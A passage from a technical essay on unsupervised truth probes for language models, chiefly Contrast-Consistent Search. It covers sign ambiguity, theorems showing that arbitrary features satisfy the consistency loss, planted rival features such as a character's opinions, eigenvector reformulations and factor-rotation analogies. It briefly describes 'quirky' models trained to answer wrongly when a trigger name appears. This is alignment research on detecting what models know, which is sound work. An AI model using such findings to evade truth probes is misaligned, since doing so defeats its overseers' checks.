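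With loadings of 0.8, the probe's outputs for any two wordings correlate at 0.64, and even four wordings then determine the factor fairly well.

Recording more of the network doesn't remove this indeterminacy. The model processes each wording separately, so no single activation contains the belief that supposedly stays the same across wordings. The model may not have such a belief, and may only form a new estimate for each wording. Three wordings barely test whether it does, because a single factor is hard to rule out with fewer than four.

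Researchers have one advantage over psychologists here, because they can test a model on a hundred paraphrases of the same proposition without fatigue affecting the results. But the paraphrases may share more than the proposition. If many of them contain the same unusual word, their residuals are correlated, and the table understates the indeterminacy.

### Which end is true?

Every probe has a mirror image, with weights −θ and constant −b, that turns each output p into 1 − p. A psychologist can settle the sign by looking at the tests, but CCS has no such information. Its original loss does differ between some mirror images. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.6 give a loss of 0.40, twice the loss for outputs of 0.4 and 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues call this an unmotivated downward bias and correct it. A preference for low outputs could not reveal the sign, because every contrast pair contains one true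 text and one false one.

Published evaluations therefore use labels to choose the sign. Burns et al. and Fry et al. both take whichever sign gives the higher accuracy on the test set. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley et al. (2023) call the problem "sign ambiguity" and reverse any probe that scores below chance on a separate labelled set.

Choosing the sign takes few labels if the probe is accurate, because it is a single yes-or-no choice. If a probe separates true from false statements with 90% accuracy, a majority vote over five labelled statements picks the right sign 99% of the time. The statements can be easy ones, on which people and the model almost certainly agree. For a probe with 60% accuracy, a five-label vote is right only 68% of the time.

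Choosing the sign on the test set also raises the reported accuracy, since no probe can then score below 50%. Random directions would average 50% if their signs were left to chance. In the experiments of Fry and colleagues, they averaged 63.9%, compared with 71.1% for CCS and 86.7% for probes trained with labels. Random directions therefore achieved about two thirds of CCS's lead over 50%. On one of the models tested, GPT-Neo, they did slightly better than CCS, at 56.0% against 55.1%. Chance explains little of the random directions' lead over 50%, because choosing the better sign for random guesses on a test set of 400 questions gives an accuracy of only about 52%. Most of the lead must come from information about the answer that the random directions carry.

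If researchers choose the sign separately for each test set, they can miss a reversal. A probe that gave high scores to true statements about films and to false statements about cities would look accurate on both, but nobody would know whether a high score meant true or false on a third subject. Mallen and colleagues avoid this by choosing the sign on the same kind of data as the training set, so that a reversal elsewhere counts as an error.

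Weak probes are the most likely to be given the wrong sign, and CCS is often weak. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS as a detector of false answers from four Llama and Qwen models. Its average scores for different kinds of task ranged from 50.7 to 74.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect ranking. None of the 32 averages fell below 50, as one would expect if labels had been used to choose the signs.

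### Choosing the sign without labels

Burns and colleagues suggest using "and" and "or" to find a probe's sign, that is, which of its two groups is the true one. Negation can't reveal the sign, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves opposites as opposites. Suppose a probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "Snakes are mammals" in the other. If the grouping is right, one of the two statements is false, so "Cats are mammals and snakes are mammals" must also be false, and the group the probe puts it in is the false group. Joining the statements with "or" gives a true sentence, which should land in the other group. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

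For this to work, the model has to evaluate compound sentences, and the result has to show up along the direction the probe learned from simple ones. The evidence is mixed. *CCS on compound sentences*, which describes about 500 evaluations on Llama 2 70B, suggests that CCS probes trained on simple sentences are unlikely to carry over to compound ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, did carry over to sentences with "and" and to sentences with "or". They did notably worse with "or" on animal classes, chemical element symbols and Spanish-English translations.

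Modest transfer might be enough, because the researcher needs to make only one decision and can pool many pairs of statements. A systematic error would be more serious. If a probe put every long sentence in the same group, a test using conjunctions would label that group false whatever it contained. Repeating the test with disjunctions would expose the error, because it would label the same group true.

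### Choosing and naming a direction

For probes, choosing among directions and naming the one chosen seem to be bigger problems than the indeterminacy of scores. This is an inference, since none of these studies compares the problems directly, and it applies only when the activation coordinates are treated as the tests. If the tests are instead a few different wordings, all three problems can be serious.

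Experiments by Mallen and colleagues give the best support for it. The researchers trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. On addition problems, for instance, the models learned to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high when the prompt named Bob. The researchers scored a probe by how much of the gap it closed between a probe for Bob's answers (0) and a probe for the correct answers in Alice's prompts (1).

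A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts scored 0.98, so the activations still contained almost all the information needed to tell true from false. CCS scored 0.54 on Bob's hard questions after training on Alice's easy ones, but only 0.15 after training on all the questions, including Bob's. Its sign was set using correct labels in both cases. Neither missing information nor a wrong sign can explain the drop, which suggests that CCS had found directions that tracked something other than truth.

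Varying the wording had a similar effect on one of the models, Mistral 7B. When each question used a template picked at random from a set of ten or more, the CCS score fell from 0.67 to −0.01, while the score of a probe trained with labels on the same kind of contrast pairs fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. Ending every template with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised the CCS score to 0.52.

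Fry and colleagues found that repeated runs of CCS on the same data produced directions with an average cosine similarity of only 0.78. The first principal component had an average cosine similarity of 0.17 with the CCS directions, yet it was slightly more accurate (73.1% versus 71.1%). Two probes with these accuracies could disagree on anywhere from 2% to 56% of the questions, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped.

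Choosing between such solutions requires an extra rule, just as it does when psychologists choose a rotation. The principal-component method relies on variance, but Burns and colleagues point out that variance is not intrinsic to a network's behaviour, because one can stretch a direction in the activations and adjust the later layers so that the model behaves the same.

After choosing a direction, a researcher still has to work out what it represents. A direction for what is true and a direction for what people say is true would both give every statement an exact score, so exact scores do not show which of the two the probe has found.

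Even calling the outputs probabilities can mislead. Fry and colleagues applied CCS separately to UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the text, and its decoder, which produces the answer, using yes-no questions about short passages. CCS was right 52.3% of the time on the encoder and 97.8% of the time on the decoder, yet its outputs were much more confident on the encoder. Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop interpreting the outputs as probabilities.

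## Which other features satisfy the same consistency constraints?

Farquhar and colleagues base their case against CCS on two theorems, each proved in a few lines of algebra. The theorems cover every yes-or-no property of the questions, even one unrelated to the answers, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters.

### Any property of the questions fits

Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the chosen property and 0 if it doesn't. According to the first theorem, a probe that outputs h(q) on the "yes" text and 1 − h(q) on the "no" text has the lowest possible CCS loss, and its answer to every question is h(q).

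To prove it, put the two outputs into the losses. Since 1 − p⁻ equals h(q), which is also p⁺, the consistency loss is [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0. One of the two outputs is always 0, so the confidence loss is 0 as well. The final estimate is ½[h(q) + h(q)] = h(q). For the even number of letters, four questions come out like this:

| Question | Letters | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
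| Are cats mammals? | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Are snakes mammals? | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| Are cats reptiles? | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| Is Paris in France? | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |

The probe is perfectly consistent and confident, but half of its answers are wrong. A real probe can only approach zero loss, because a sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1. However, outputs of 0.999 and 0.001 already reduce the loss to one millionth.

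### Any probe can be turned into any other

The second theorem shows that for any probe and any yes-or-no property g, there is another probe with exactly the same loss whose answers are g(q). Trained probes usually have some loss left, and a probe for truth is therefore not guaranteed to have less of it than a probe for something else.

For each question q, the new probe keeps both of the old probe's outputs if the old answer already equals g(q). Otherwise, it replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. This replacement reverses the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, so the consistency loss, which is the square of that expression, stays the same. The estimate p̃ becomes 1 − p̃, which reverses the answer unless p̃ is exactly 0.5.

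The confidence loss needs more care, because the original version checks only for outputs near 0. Suppose the old outputs are 0.9 and 0.2, so the new ones are 0.1 and 0.8. The original confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01, though the second probe is just as confident as the first. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for their corrected loss:

L_confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

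The replacement only swaps the four numbers in the brackets, so their minimum doesn't change. In the example, the minimum is 0.1 before and after, and the total loss is 0.02 for both probes.

Factor analysts face a milder version of this problem. They can reverse a factor's sign without changing any correlation, but they have to reverse it for everyone at once. The CCS loss allows a separate reversal for each question, so 600 questions give 600 free signs instead of one. This comparison is an inference from the two sets of equations. Farquhar and colleagues themselves compare their result to a 2019 finding by Locatello and colleagues that it also seems impossible for networks to separate the underlying causes of variation in unlabelled data without supervision.

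### How much does consistency rule out?

Consistency rules out many labellings. A set of n questions gives 2n statements, which can be labelled true or false in 4ⁿ ways. If the two statements in each pair must get opposite labels, choosing one label fixes the other, so only 2ⁿ labellings remain. For ten questions, the number falls from 1,048,576 to 1,024.

The 1,024 consistent labellings include every possible way to answer ten yes-no questions, even the one in which every answer is wrong. The consistency constraint removes only the labellings that contradict themselves.

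A stricter rule helps only up to a point. Suppose A is "Cats are mammals", B is "Snakes are mammals", and the third question asks about "A and B". Negation alone leaves eight labellings of the three. Logic also requires "A and B" to be true exactly when both parts are, which leaves four:

| A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | false |
| false | false | false |

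Each row describes a possible world, and we can learn only from zoology that ours is the second. Adding "A or B", or any longer compound, would add a column but rule out no rows, because the rules of logic hold in all four worlds. The conjunction does rule out the second row with every truth value flipped, so it can help find a probe's sign.

### Why the rival features survive the subtraction

We can see which irrelevant features are removed by subtracting the "yes" and "no" means if we write everything as +1 or −1. Let s be +1 for a text that ends in "Yes" and −1 for one that ends in "No". Let h(q) now be +1 if the question has some property and −1 if it doesn't, and suppose half of the questions have it.

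| What the probe reads | "Yes" text | "No" text | Opposite within the pair? | After subtracting the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The final word, s | +1 | −1 | yes | 0 for every text |
| The property, h(q) | h(q) | h(q) | no | unchanged |
| Their product, s·h(q) | h(q) | −h(q) | yes | unchanged |

Only the product passes both tests, and truth is a product of the same form. Let a(q) be +1 if the right answer is yes and −1 if it is no. A text is then true when s·a(q) is +1. For example, "Are snakes mammals? No" gives −1 × −1 = +1. Truth is therefore the case in which h equals a, and the losses and the subtraction do not distinguish it from other choices of h.

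The property doesn't need to split the questions evenly. If 90% of the questions have it, the product averages 0.8 over the "yes" texts, and subtracting this leaves values of 0.2 and −1.8. These still reverse exactly within each pair. Their variance falls from 1 to 0.36, and it reaches zero only if the property is the same for every question.

However, a linear probe cannot multiply s by h. If the activations carried only s and h, the probe's total before the sigmoid would be w₁s + w₂h + b. To read the product, the probe would need this total to be positive when s and h are both +1 or both −1, and negative when they differ. The totals in the two matching cases add up to 2b, so b would have to be positive. The totals in the two mixed cases also add up to 2b, so b would have to be negative as well, which is impossible. The probe can therefore find s·h(q) only if the model has already computed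 something like it.

A model has an obvious reason to compute s·a(q), since it often helps to know whether a text is true. Its reason to combine two unrelated features is less clear. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* tests whether models do this (XOR is the logical operation "either but not both", which corresponds to the product of signs). Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, had claimed in an argument with its author that models represent such products. The author found the claim "absolutely bonkers" and ran the tests to refute it.

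The experiment used statements about the locations of cities and their negations, half prefixed with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". The product of the features "contains a negation" and "begins with Alice" has no apparent use, but probes trained with labels recovered it from the activations of Llama-2-13B with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The author then subtracted the mean activation of the negated statements from those statements, and did the same for the unnegated ones, as CCS does with the two halves of its contrast pairs. Afterwards no linear probe could detect whether a statement contained a negation, but the product could still be recovered.

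Other evidence is weaker. A commenter who tried a similar product on a different model reached more than 90% accuracy on each of the two features but at most 75% on their product, and a probe can reach 75% by computing an "or". Even in Llama-2-13B, the product accounted for much less of the variation than the two features did. The negation lay along the first principal component and the name along the third, while the product appeared only from the sixth onwards.

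Models probably carry many such products, but not all of them. Another commenter used a theorem by Forster to show that linear probes can read every product of N independent features only if the activations have at least 2^(N/2) dimensions. Llama-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so N can be at most 24.

Some products could even give a probe high accuracy. A film review that contains "great" is usually positive, so the product of "the review contains 'great'" and "the text ends in 'positive'" often agrees with the truth. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggests that probes on small models may score well on reviews through clues like this, even if the models have no general representation of truth.

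### Can a linear probe express every property?

The theorems allow any function as a probe, whereas CCS uses a linear one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They prove that probes with arbitrary answers exist, but not that a linear probe can give such answers or that training would find these probes.

CCS outputs "yes" when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Because the sigmoid always increases and the constant b cancels, this happens exactly when θ·d is positive, where d is the "yes" activation minus the "no" activation. Each question is therefore a point d in activation space, and the probe classifies it by which side of a flat surface through the origin it falls on.

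A linear probe can sort n questions in every possible way if the space has at least n dimensions and the points are in general position, which here means that they are linearly independent. For two questions at (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights θ = (t₁, t₂ − t₁) produce any chosen totals t₁ and t₂. In general, choosing totals for n questions gives n linear equations in the probe's weights, which always have a solution under these conditions.

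Burns and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training, usually 600 questions. Each GPT-J activation has 4,096 numbers, which is enough to satisfy the 1,200 equations that fix both outputs for every question, and so to bring the loss close to zero. Subtracting the means excludes only two of the 2⁶⁰⁰ sortings, the ones that give every question the same answer, because the centred points add up to zero and so cannot all lie on one side. All this assumes that the original activations are in general position, which is plausible for questions about different things but less so for several wordings of the same question.

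When questions outnumber dimensions, a linear probe can no longer produce every sorting. *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, by Thomas Cover and Bradley Efron, gives the exact number for points in general position and traces it to the 19th-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. For n questions in d dimensions, it is twice the sum of the first d binomial coefficients of n − 1. Ten questions in three dimensions allow

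2 × (1 + 9 + 36) = 92

of the 1,024 sortings.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Nine questions in three dimensions allow 74 sortings. In 18 of these, the surface can pass exactly through the tenth point, and a slight tilt then puts that point on either side. Each of the 18 therefore produces two sortings and each of the others produces one, for a total of 74 + 18 = 92. The share rises quickly as dimensions are added:

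| Dimensions | Sortings of ten questions | Share of all 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 20 | 2% |
| 3 | 92 | 9% |
| 5 | 512 | 50% |
| 8 | 1,004 | 98% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% |

A linear probe can produce exactly half of the possible sortings when there are twice as many questions as dimensions, which for GPT-J means 8,192 questions. With 10,000 questions, the share is close to zero, but the probe can still produce more than 10 to the power 2,900 sortings. Linearity therefore constrains the probe when there are enough questions, but only very loosely.

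The count applies only to the questions used in training. There is no reason to expect a probe that fits random answers to 600 questions to give useful answers to the 601st. For new questions, the competing features that matter are those the model computes for questions in general, and only experiments can show which of these CCS finds.

### What CCS found when researchers planted a rival

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in 2023 by adding rival features to the prompts. They used three of the 2022 datasets: one of film reviews, one of yes-no questions about short passages, and one of texts to sort by topic. The models were Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They ran every method from 50 random starts and reported all the runs, not just the one with the lowest loss.

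In the first experiment, both texts of a pair ended in the same randomly assigned word, "Banana" or "Shed". On film reviews with Chinchilla, all the methods that worked without labels fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews' sentiment. Principal components and k-means, a standard clustering method, sorted the reviews by the added word instead. CCS gave two kinds of result, although its runs differed only in their random starting weights. In a substantial number of runs, it identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

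A probe that depended only on the added word, "Banana" or "Shed", would give both texts of a pair the same output. As the sign table shows, a probe whose predictions for the pairs track the word must depend on the product of the word and the "positive" or "negative" before it. CCS found such a probe, so Chinchilla's activations must have carried that product. Subtracting the means could not remove it, because each word appeared in half of the pairs.

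The effect depended on the data and the model. When Chinchilla sorted texts by topic, the right answer was more prominent than the added word. Principal components and k-means still found the answer, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the added word, though CCS again could find either one. On the topic data with T5-11B, every method without labels performed at chance, even though a probe trained with labels could solve the task.

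The second experiment replaced "Banana" with a more natural feature, the opinion of a character named Alice. The prompt introduced her as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it gave her opinion of the sentiment, positive or negative, chosen at random, followed by "I think it is" and one of the two labels. With Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. CCS no longer split into two groups. The pattern was similar across Chinchilla's layers and across most of the other datasets and models, but T5-FLAN-XXL needed several repetitions of Alice's opinion before the methods predicted it.

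The probe seems to have found Alice's belief, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it may only detect whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text are the same word. This design cannot separate the two explanations, because the label agrees with Alice exactly when the words match. The prompt also says that everyone copies Alice, so her answer is probably the model's prediction for the next word. A probe that read that prediction would give the same results.

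In the third experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting three texts by topic and stated that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. The test text followed, without her answer. Half of the test texts were about companies. The researchers used only the other half to choose the probe's sign, so a reversal on companies would count as an error.

With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on all other topics. Word matching can't explain this, because the prompt contained no opinion to match. These probes track s·a(q)·c(q), where c(q) is −1 for companies and +1 for other topics. This product changes sign within each pair, just as truth does.

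This result is the most interesting of the three but also the least robust. Principal components and k-means remained accurate on companies, although plots of the activations showed separate clusters for Alice's answers. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate with and without the story about Alice. Probes on T5-11B mostly separated companies from everything else with either prompt. The experiment shows that, in one model, CCS can learn a character's answers or something that matches them. It doesn't show how often this would happen without such a prompt.

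Keeping only the run with the lowest loss would not necessarily have avoided these failures, because the theorems give no reason to expect the probes for truth to have the lower loss. CCS also tended to agree with principal components, which are computed without the consistency constraint, so something else seems to determine which rival feature CCS finds.

### How many truth-like features are there?

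Burns replied to the general worry in 2022, before these experiments, by arguing that truth-like features are few enough to list. Tracking whether a statement is true, and whether a person would call it true, may be useful for a model. Tracking whether Bill Gates would call it true is much less useful unless the prompt mentions him. If a search found only a handful of candidates, a researcher could choose among them with a few more yes-or-no facts. Burns guessed that one to three would be enough, and thought that needing even ten, which could separate 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

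Farquhar and colleagues disagree because language models can represent a very large number of features, and representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and people with various superstitions helps them predict internet text. Any set of beliefs that includes a yes or no answer to every question passes the consistency test.

The two sides disagree partly because Burns was counting the features that a model represents consistently, whatever the prompt, while his critics were counting those it can represent when a prompt calls for them. The experiments with Alice bear on the second number, because the prompts introduced her. Farquhar's team also looked for the beliefs of people the prompts didn't mention, using statements associated with political outlooks and their typical mistakes. The resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy, which could mean that the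 model had no such features or that CCS was too weak to find them.

The number of consistent features also depends on what counts as a feature. One reader of Burns's proposal imagined a model that stores each of d facts on its own coordinate, with +1 for the fact and −1 for its negation. Any direction whose weights are all +1 or −1 then gives each fact and its negation opposite scores, so there are 2^d consistent directions. Another reader objected that a model with a limited number of parameters cannot compute exponentially many features. Both are right, because the imagined model computes only d features, which can be combined into 2^d directions. The larger number is the relevant one for CCS, because CCS searches over directions.

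Real models probably don't give each fact its own coordinate, but they might store facts in groups, such as those that one political party accepts and another rejects. With twenty groups on separate directions, there would be about a million ways to choose which groups to reverse. A probe could be consistent under any of them, even if it were right about some subjects and wrong about others.

To list the candidates, Burns suggested finding one truth-like feature and then searching for another that is uncorrelated with it. On questions people can answer, what is true and what a person would say is true nearly always agree, so this search would miss the feature that represents what a person would say, which is the one Burns most wanted to distinguish from the model's own view.

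## What makes a method settle on one direction rather than another?

Every run of CCS ends with a single direction, although the two losses are compatible with a vast number of directions. Something other than logical consistency must therefore determine which one it finds. Farquhar and colleagues name the prompt, the model and the optimization algorithm as possible influences. The best-documented influence is salience, which acts mainly through the confidence loss.

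### Which of the two losses does the work?

Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Llama-2-7b with both losses, with the confidence loss alone and with the consistency loss alone. They used five datasets on which CCS does well. The table gives the mean accuracy and its standard deviation over random starts, in percent:

| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
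| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 66 ± 11 |
| Spanish-English translations | 99 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 | 64 ± 13 |
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 98 ± 4 | 70 ± 14 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 67 ± 9 |
| Film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 |

The confidence loss nearly matches CCS on its own, even though it contains no rule about negation. The consistency loss, which expresses the logic of negation, averages about 65% on its own. That is close to the 63.9% that Fry and colleagues got from random directions, though on other models and datasets. Adding the consistency loss to the confidence loss still makes the results steadier and gains six points on film reviews.

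Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to stop the probe from returning 0.5 for every text. To test whether the loss does anything else, Schouten and Bloem blocked that solution in other ways. They fixed the length of θ so that the weights could not shrink to zero, and removed the directions along which the training data do not vary. With both changes, the consistency loss alone still reached only 58% to 74%.

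The confidence loss must therefore have another effect. It favours directions in which the activations spread widely when the length of θ is fixed, because the sigmoid's output is close to 0 or 1 only if θ·x is far from zero. On film reviews, the directions that Schouten and Bloem found with the consistency loss alone lay almost entirely outside the space spanned by the first few principal components. Adding the confidence loss moved them towards that space. The directions found with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first principal component.

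The consistency loss needs this help because it can be lower for a probe that treats a statement and its negation alike than for one that separates them. Along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, a probe might return 0.51 for both, giving a consistency loss of (0.51 + 0.51 − 1)² = 0.0004. A useful probe that returns 0.9 and 0.15 has a loss of 0.0025, about six times as much. Schouten and Bloem conclude that consistency should be relative, meaning that the two scores should nearly cancel compared with their own size.

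### CCS as an eigenproblem

We can optimize relative consistency without training a probe step by step. For any direction v, let a = v·x⁺ be the score of the "yes" text and b = v·x⁻ the score of the "no" text, both after subtracting the means and before applying the sigmoid. If v is perfectly consistent, b = −a for every question.

Schouten and Bloem build two matrices with one row per question. The commonality matrix C = X⁺ + X⁻ contains the sum of each question's two activations, and the displacement matrix D = X⁺ − X⁻ contains their difference. Suppose a question's activations are (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first number tracks the topic and the second tracks truth. Their sum is (6, 0), which keeps only the topic, and their difference is (0, 2), which keeps only truth. A good direction should therefore be one along which the rows of C vary little and the rows of D vary a lot.

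To make the comparison relative, one version of the method subtracts the overall variation from the variation in C. If X contains all the activations, the direction should make

vᵀ(CᵀC − XᵀX)v

as small as possible. The solution is an eigenvector of the matrix in brackets, a direction that the matrix only stretches or flips, and the stretching factor is its eigenvalue. A computer can calculate all the eigenvectors directly, so there is no random start. For a single question the expression reduces to (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab. The method thus looks for the direction along which the two scores in a pair, multiplied together, give the most negative total. Starting from D gives −2ab and the same eigenvectors in reverse order. A second version divides by the overall variation instead of subtracting it.

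The principal-component method turns out to be a close relative. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, split the variance of the differences into a part for confidence, a² + b², and a part for consistency, −2ab. The table applies the three formulas, with each term averaged over the questions, to three imaginary directions:

| Direction | Scores within a pair | Principal component: a² + b² − 2ab | Subtraction: −2ab | Ratio: −2ab/(a² + b²) |
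|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 and −1, in either order | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Faint but consistent feature | 0.1 and −0.1, in either order | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Strong noise | 3 or −3, at random for each text | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The principal component picks the noise, because any large variation increases a² + b². The subtraction version picks truth. It still depends on salience, but only the salience of features that tend to reverse within pairs. The ratio version gives truth and the faint feature the same score. Stretching a direction changes the variance but not the ratio, so this version avoids Burns and colleagues' objection to relying on variance.

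However, the ratio does not single out one direction when there are few questions. With 600 questions in general position, the centred GPT-J activations span 1,198 dimensions. Requiring a + b = 0 for every question removes 599 of them, and every direction in the remaining 599-dimensional space has a perfect ratio. This count is inferred from the formula, but it fits Farquhar and colleagues' theorems.

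In Schouten and Bloem's tests, both versions matched CCS almost exactly wherever CCS was reliable. The principal component did worse when the researchers read the activation at the full stop instead of at the answer. It scored 51% on cities, 53% on Amazon reviews and 56% on comparisons, against medians of 98%, 93% and 92% for CCS. Truth was still among the leading components, but something else varied more. The second component was 97% accurate on cities and 92% on Amazon reviews, and the fourth was 94% accurate on comparisons.

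### How closely do CCS and principal components agree?

On most data the two methods behave alike. Farquhar and colleagues compared their answers question by question and found that, in every case, they agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. For example, two methods that are each 80% accurate and make unrelated errors would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the questions.

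This is a low bar, because two different methods can both struggle with the same hard questions. If each were always right on half the questions and right 60% of the time on the other half, each would still be 80% accurate, but they would agree on 76% of the questions. The formulas give a better reason to expect similar answers, because every method in the table finds the same feature when that feature reverses within pairs and accounts for most of the variation. When no such feature accounts for most of the variation, the methods can give different answers, as they did at the full stop and in the experiment where Alice gave wrong answers about companies.

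### Different starts and different probes

The direction that CCS finds can also depend on chance. Schouten and Bloem ran it from 30 random starts on each dataset, and the accuracies (in percent) varied much more on some datasets than on others:

| Dataset and position | Lowest run | Median | Highest run | Eigenproblem (subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, answer | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| SNLI, answer | 49 | 86 | 90 | 82 |
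| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48 | 93 | 94 | 89 |
| COPA, answer | 51 | 55 | 68 | 53 |
| RTE, answer | 46 | 50 | 61 | 50 |

On SNLI, a dataset about inference between sentences, a single run could produce a probe with anything from chance to 90% accuracy. Solving the eigenproblem removes this variation between runs, but its one solution is not always as accurate as the best run.

Its eigenvalues help explain the spread. On Amazon reviews, the leading eigenvalue is clearly larger than the rest, so one direction stands out as consistent. On the datasets where CCS is unreliable, several eigenvalues are similar in size, so different runs can settle on different directions.

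On COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect, the leading eigenvector tracked sentiment, which often differs between the two options just as truth does. One question is which effect is more likely after "The host served dinner to his guests." The option in which the guests went hungry scored 3.2 along this eigenvector, and the one in which they were gracious scored −2.3. Other items followed the same pattern, with unpleasant events at one end and pleasant ones at the other. The second eigenvector predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run.

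Schouten and Bloem had to inspect examples to recognise sentiment and needed labels to recognise truth. They would have needed these checks even if they had found a single large eigenvalue, because truth and popular opinion can share one eigenvector. This can happen when the two agree on every question in a dataset and therefore reverse together.

Similar results across random starts don't mean that the direction is unique either. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger ran CCS ten times on single datasets where it was accurate and found roughly the same direction each time. He counts a cosine similarity of 0.4 as large, which is fair because unrelated directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. But when he made CCS avoid the direction it had found on UnifiedQA, accuracy fell only from 92% to 91%. Combinations of the twenty orthogonal probes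 he found this way were often good probes too. He therefore estimates that choosing among them would take at least twenty yes-or-no facts, whereas Burns had hoped for one to three. Fewer would be enough if many of the combinations classify statements the same way.

One direction carried all the information available to a linear probe. Roger subtracted the mean activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and removed the resulting direction from the data. The accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels then fell to about 50%. This is compatible with the existence of twenty good orthogonal probes. In the earlier example of clusters around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), removing one coordinate leaves the other, which still separates the clusters, but removing the diagonal that joins the two means centers both clusters on the same point. Calculating the means requires labels, and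 CCS did not find this direction without them.

Even when truth is the agreed target, there may be two directions to find. Schouten and Bloem describe one that best separates true from false texts, and another along which an activation would have to move for the model to treat a true text as false. The two are the same if the other features are uncorrelated with truth, but can differ otherwise. Both versions of the eigenproblem return a single direction for both, so they cannot be used to choose between them.

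### Simple structure

Psychologists have to make a similar choice when they rotate factors. According to Peeters, fixing the rotation of m factors requires at least m² − m extra restrictions.

Thurstone proposed in the 1930s to choose the rotation with the most zeros in the table of loadings, which he called simple structure. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, quote his five rules, which include that each test should have a zero loading on at least one factor and that few tests should have sizeable loadings on both factors of any pair. A plot of the loadings on two factors should then show two streaks of points running out from the origin. Thurstone turned the axes by hand and eye until they lay along the streaks.

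In 1958 Henry Kaiser published varimax, a formula that does the same job automatically. It squares every loading, calculates the variance of the squares within each factor, and selects the rotation with the largest total variance. In the earlier example of two vocabulary tests and two map-reading tests, the squared loadings on the verbal factor are 0.64, 0.64, 0 and 0. Their variance is 0.1024, and the spatial factor has the same variance, so the total is 0.2048. After the rotation into a general ability and a leaning, every squared loading is 0.32, so the total is zero. Varimax therefore produces separate verbal and spatial abilities.

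The result follows from a preference for factors that affect only some of the tests. A general ability affects all of them, so varimax does not favor it here, whether or not the test-takers have one. Thurstone wrote that the idea met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians". In 1956 Anderson and Rubin made the objection precise by proving that if the factors are normally distributed, all rotations fit the data equally well. In that case, simpler loadings are easier to interpret, but there is no evidence that they are closer to the truth.

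### Independent factors that don't follow bell curves

The proof depends on the variables being normally distributed. Two independent standard normal variables, plotted against each other, form a round cloud that looks the same however we rotate it. By a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell, independent variables have this property only if they are normal. Two independent variables that are each +1 or −1, for example, form the four corners of a square, and we can see how far a square has been rotated.

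Independent component analysis uses departures from the bell curve to recover the original factors. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) presents it alongside principal components and factor analysis as a way to re-express data through linear combinations. The method assumes the data are a linear mixture of independent, non-normal factors. Under those conditions, the factors are identifiable up to order and sign once their scale is fixed.

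Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax can do this too. They apply it to the scores as well as the loadings, assuming that the factors are independent and have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and usually higher for variables with more extreme values. Any variable that is exactly zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. So when Thurstone looked for zeros, he was also unknowingly checking a condition under which the rotation is identifiable.

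The theorem doesn't guarantee that varimax will work on all data. Han notes in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) that the number of factors often grows with the amount of data and that the kurtosis may be close to 3, so it matters how many factors there can be, and how close to 3 the kurtosis can get, before varimax fails. Both problems could arise in a language model, which has many features.

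### Truth and Alice's opinion

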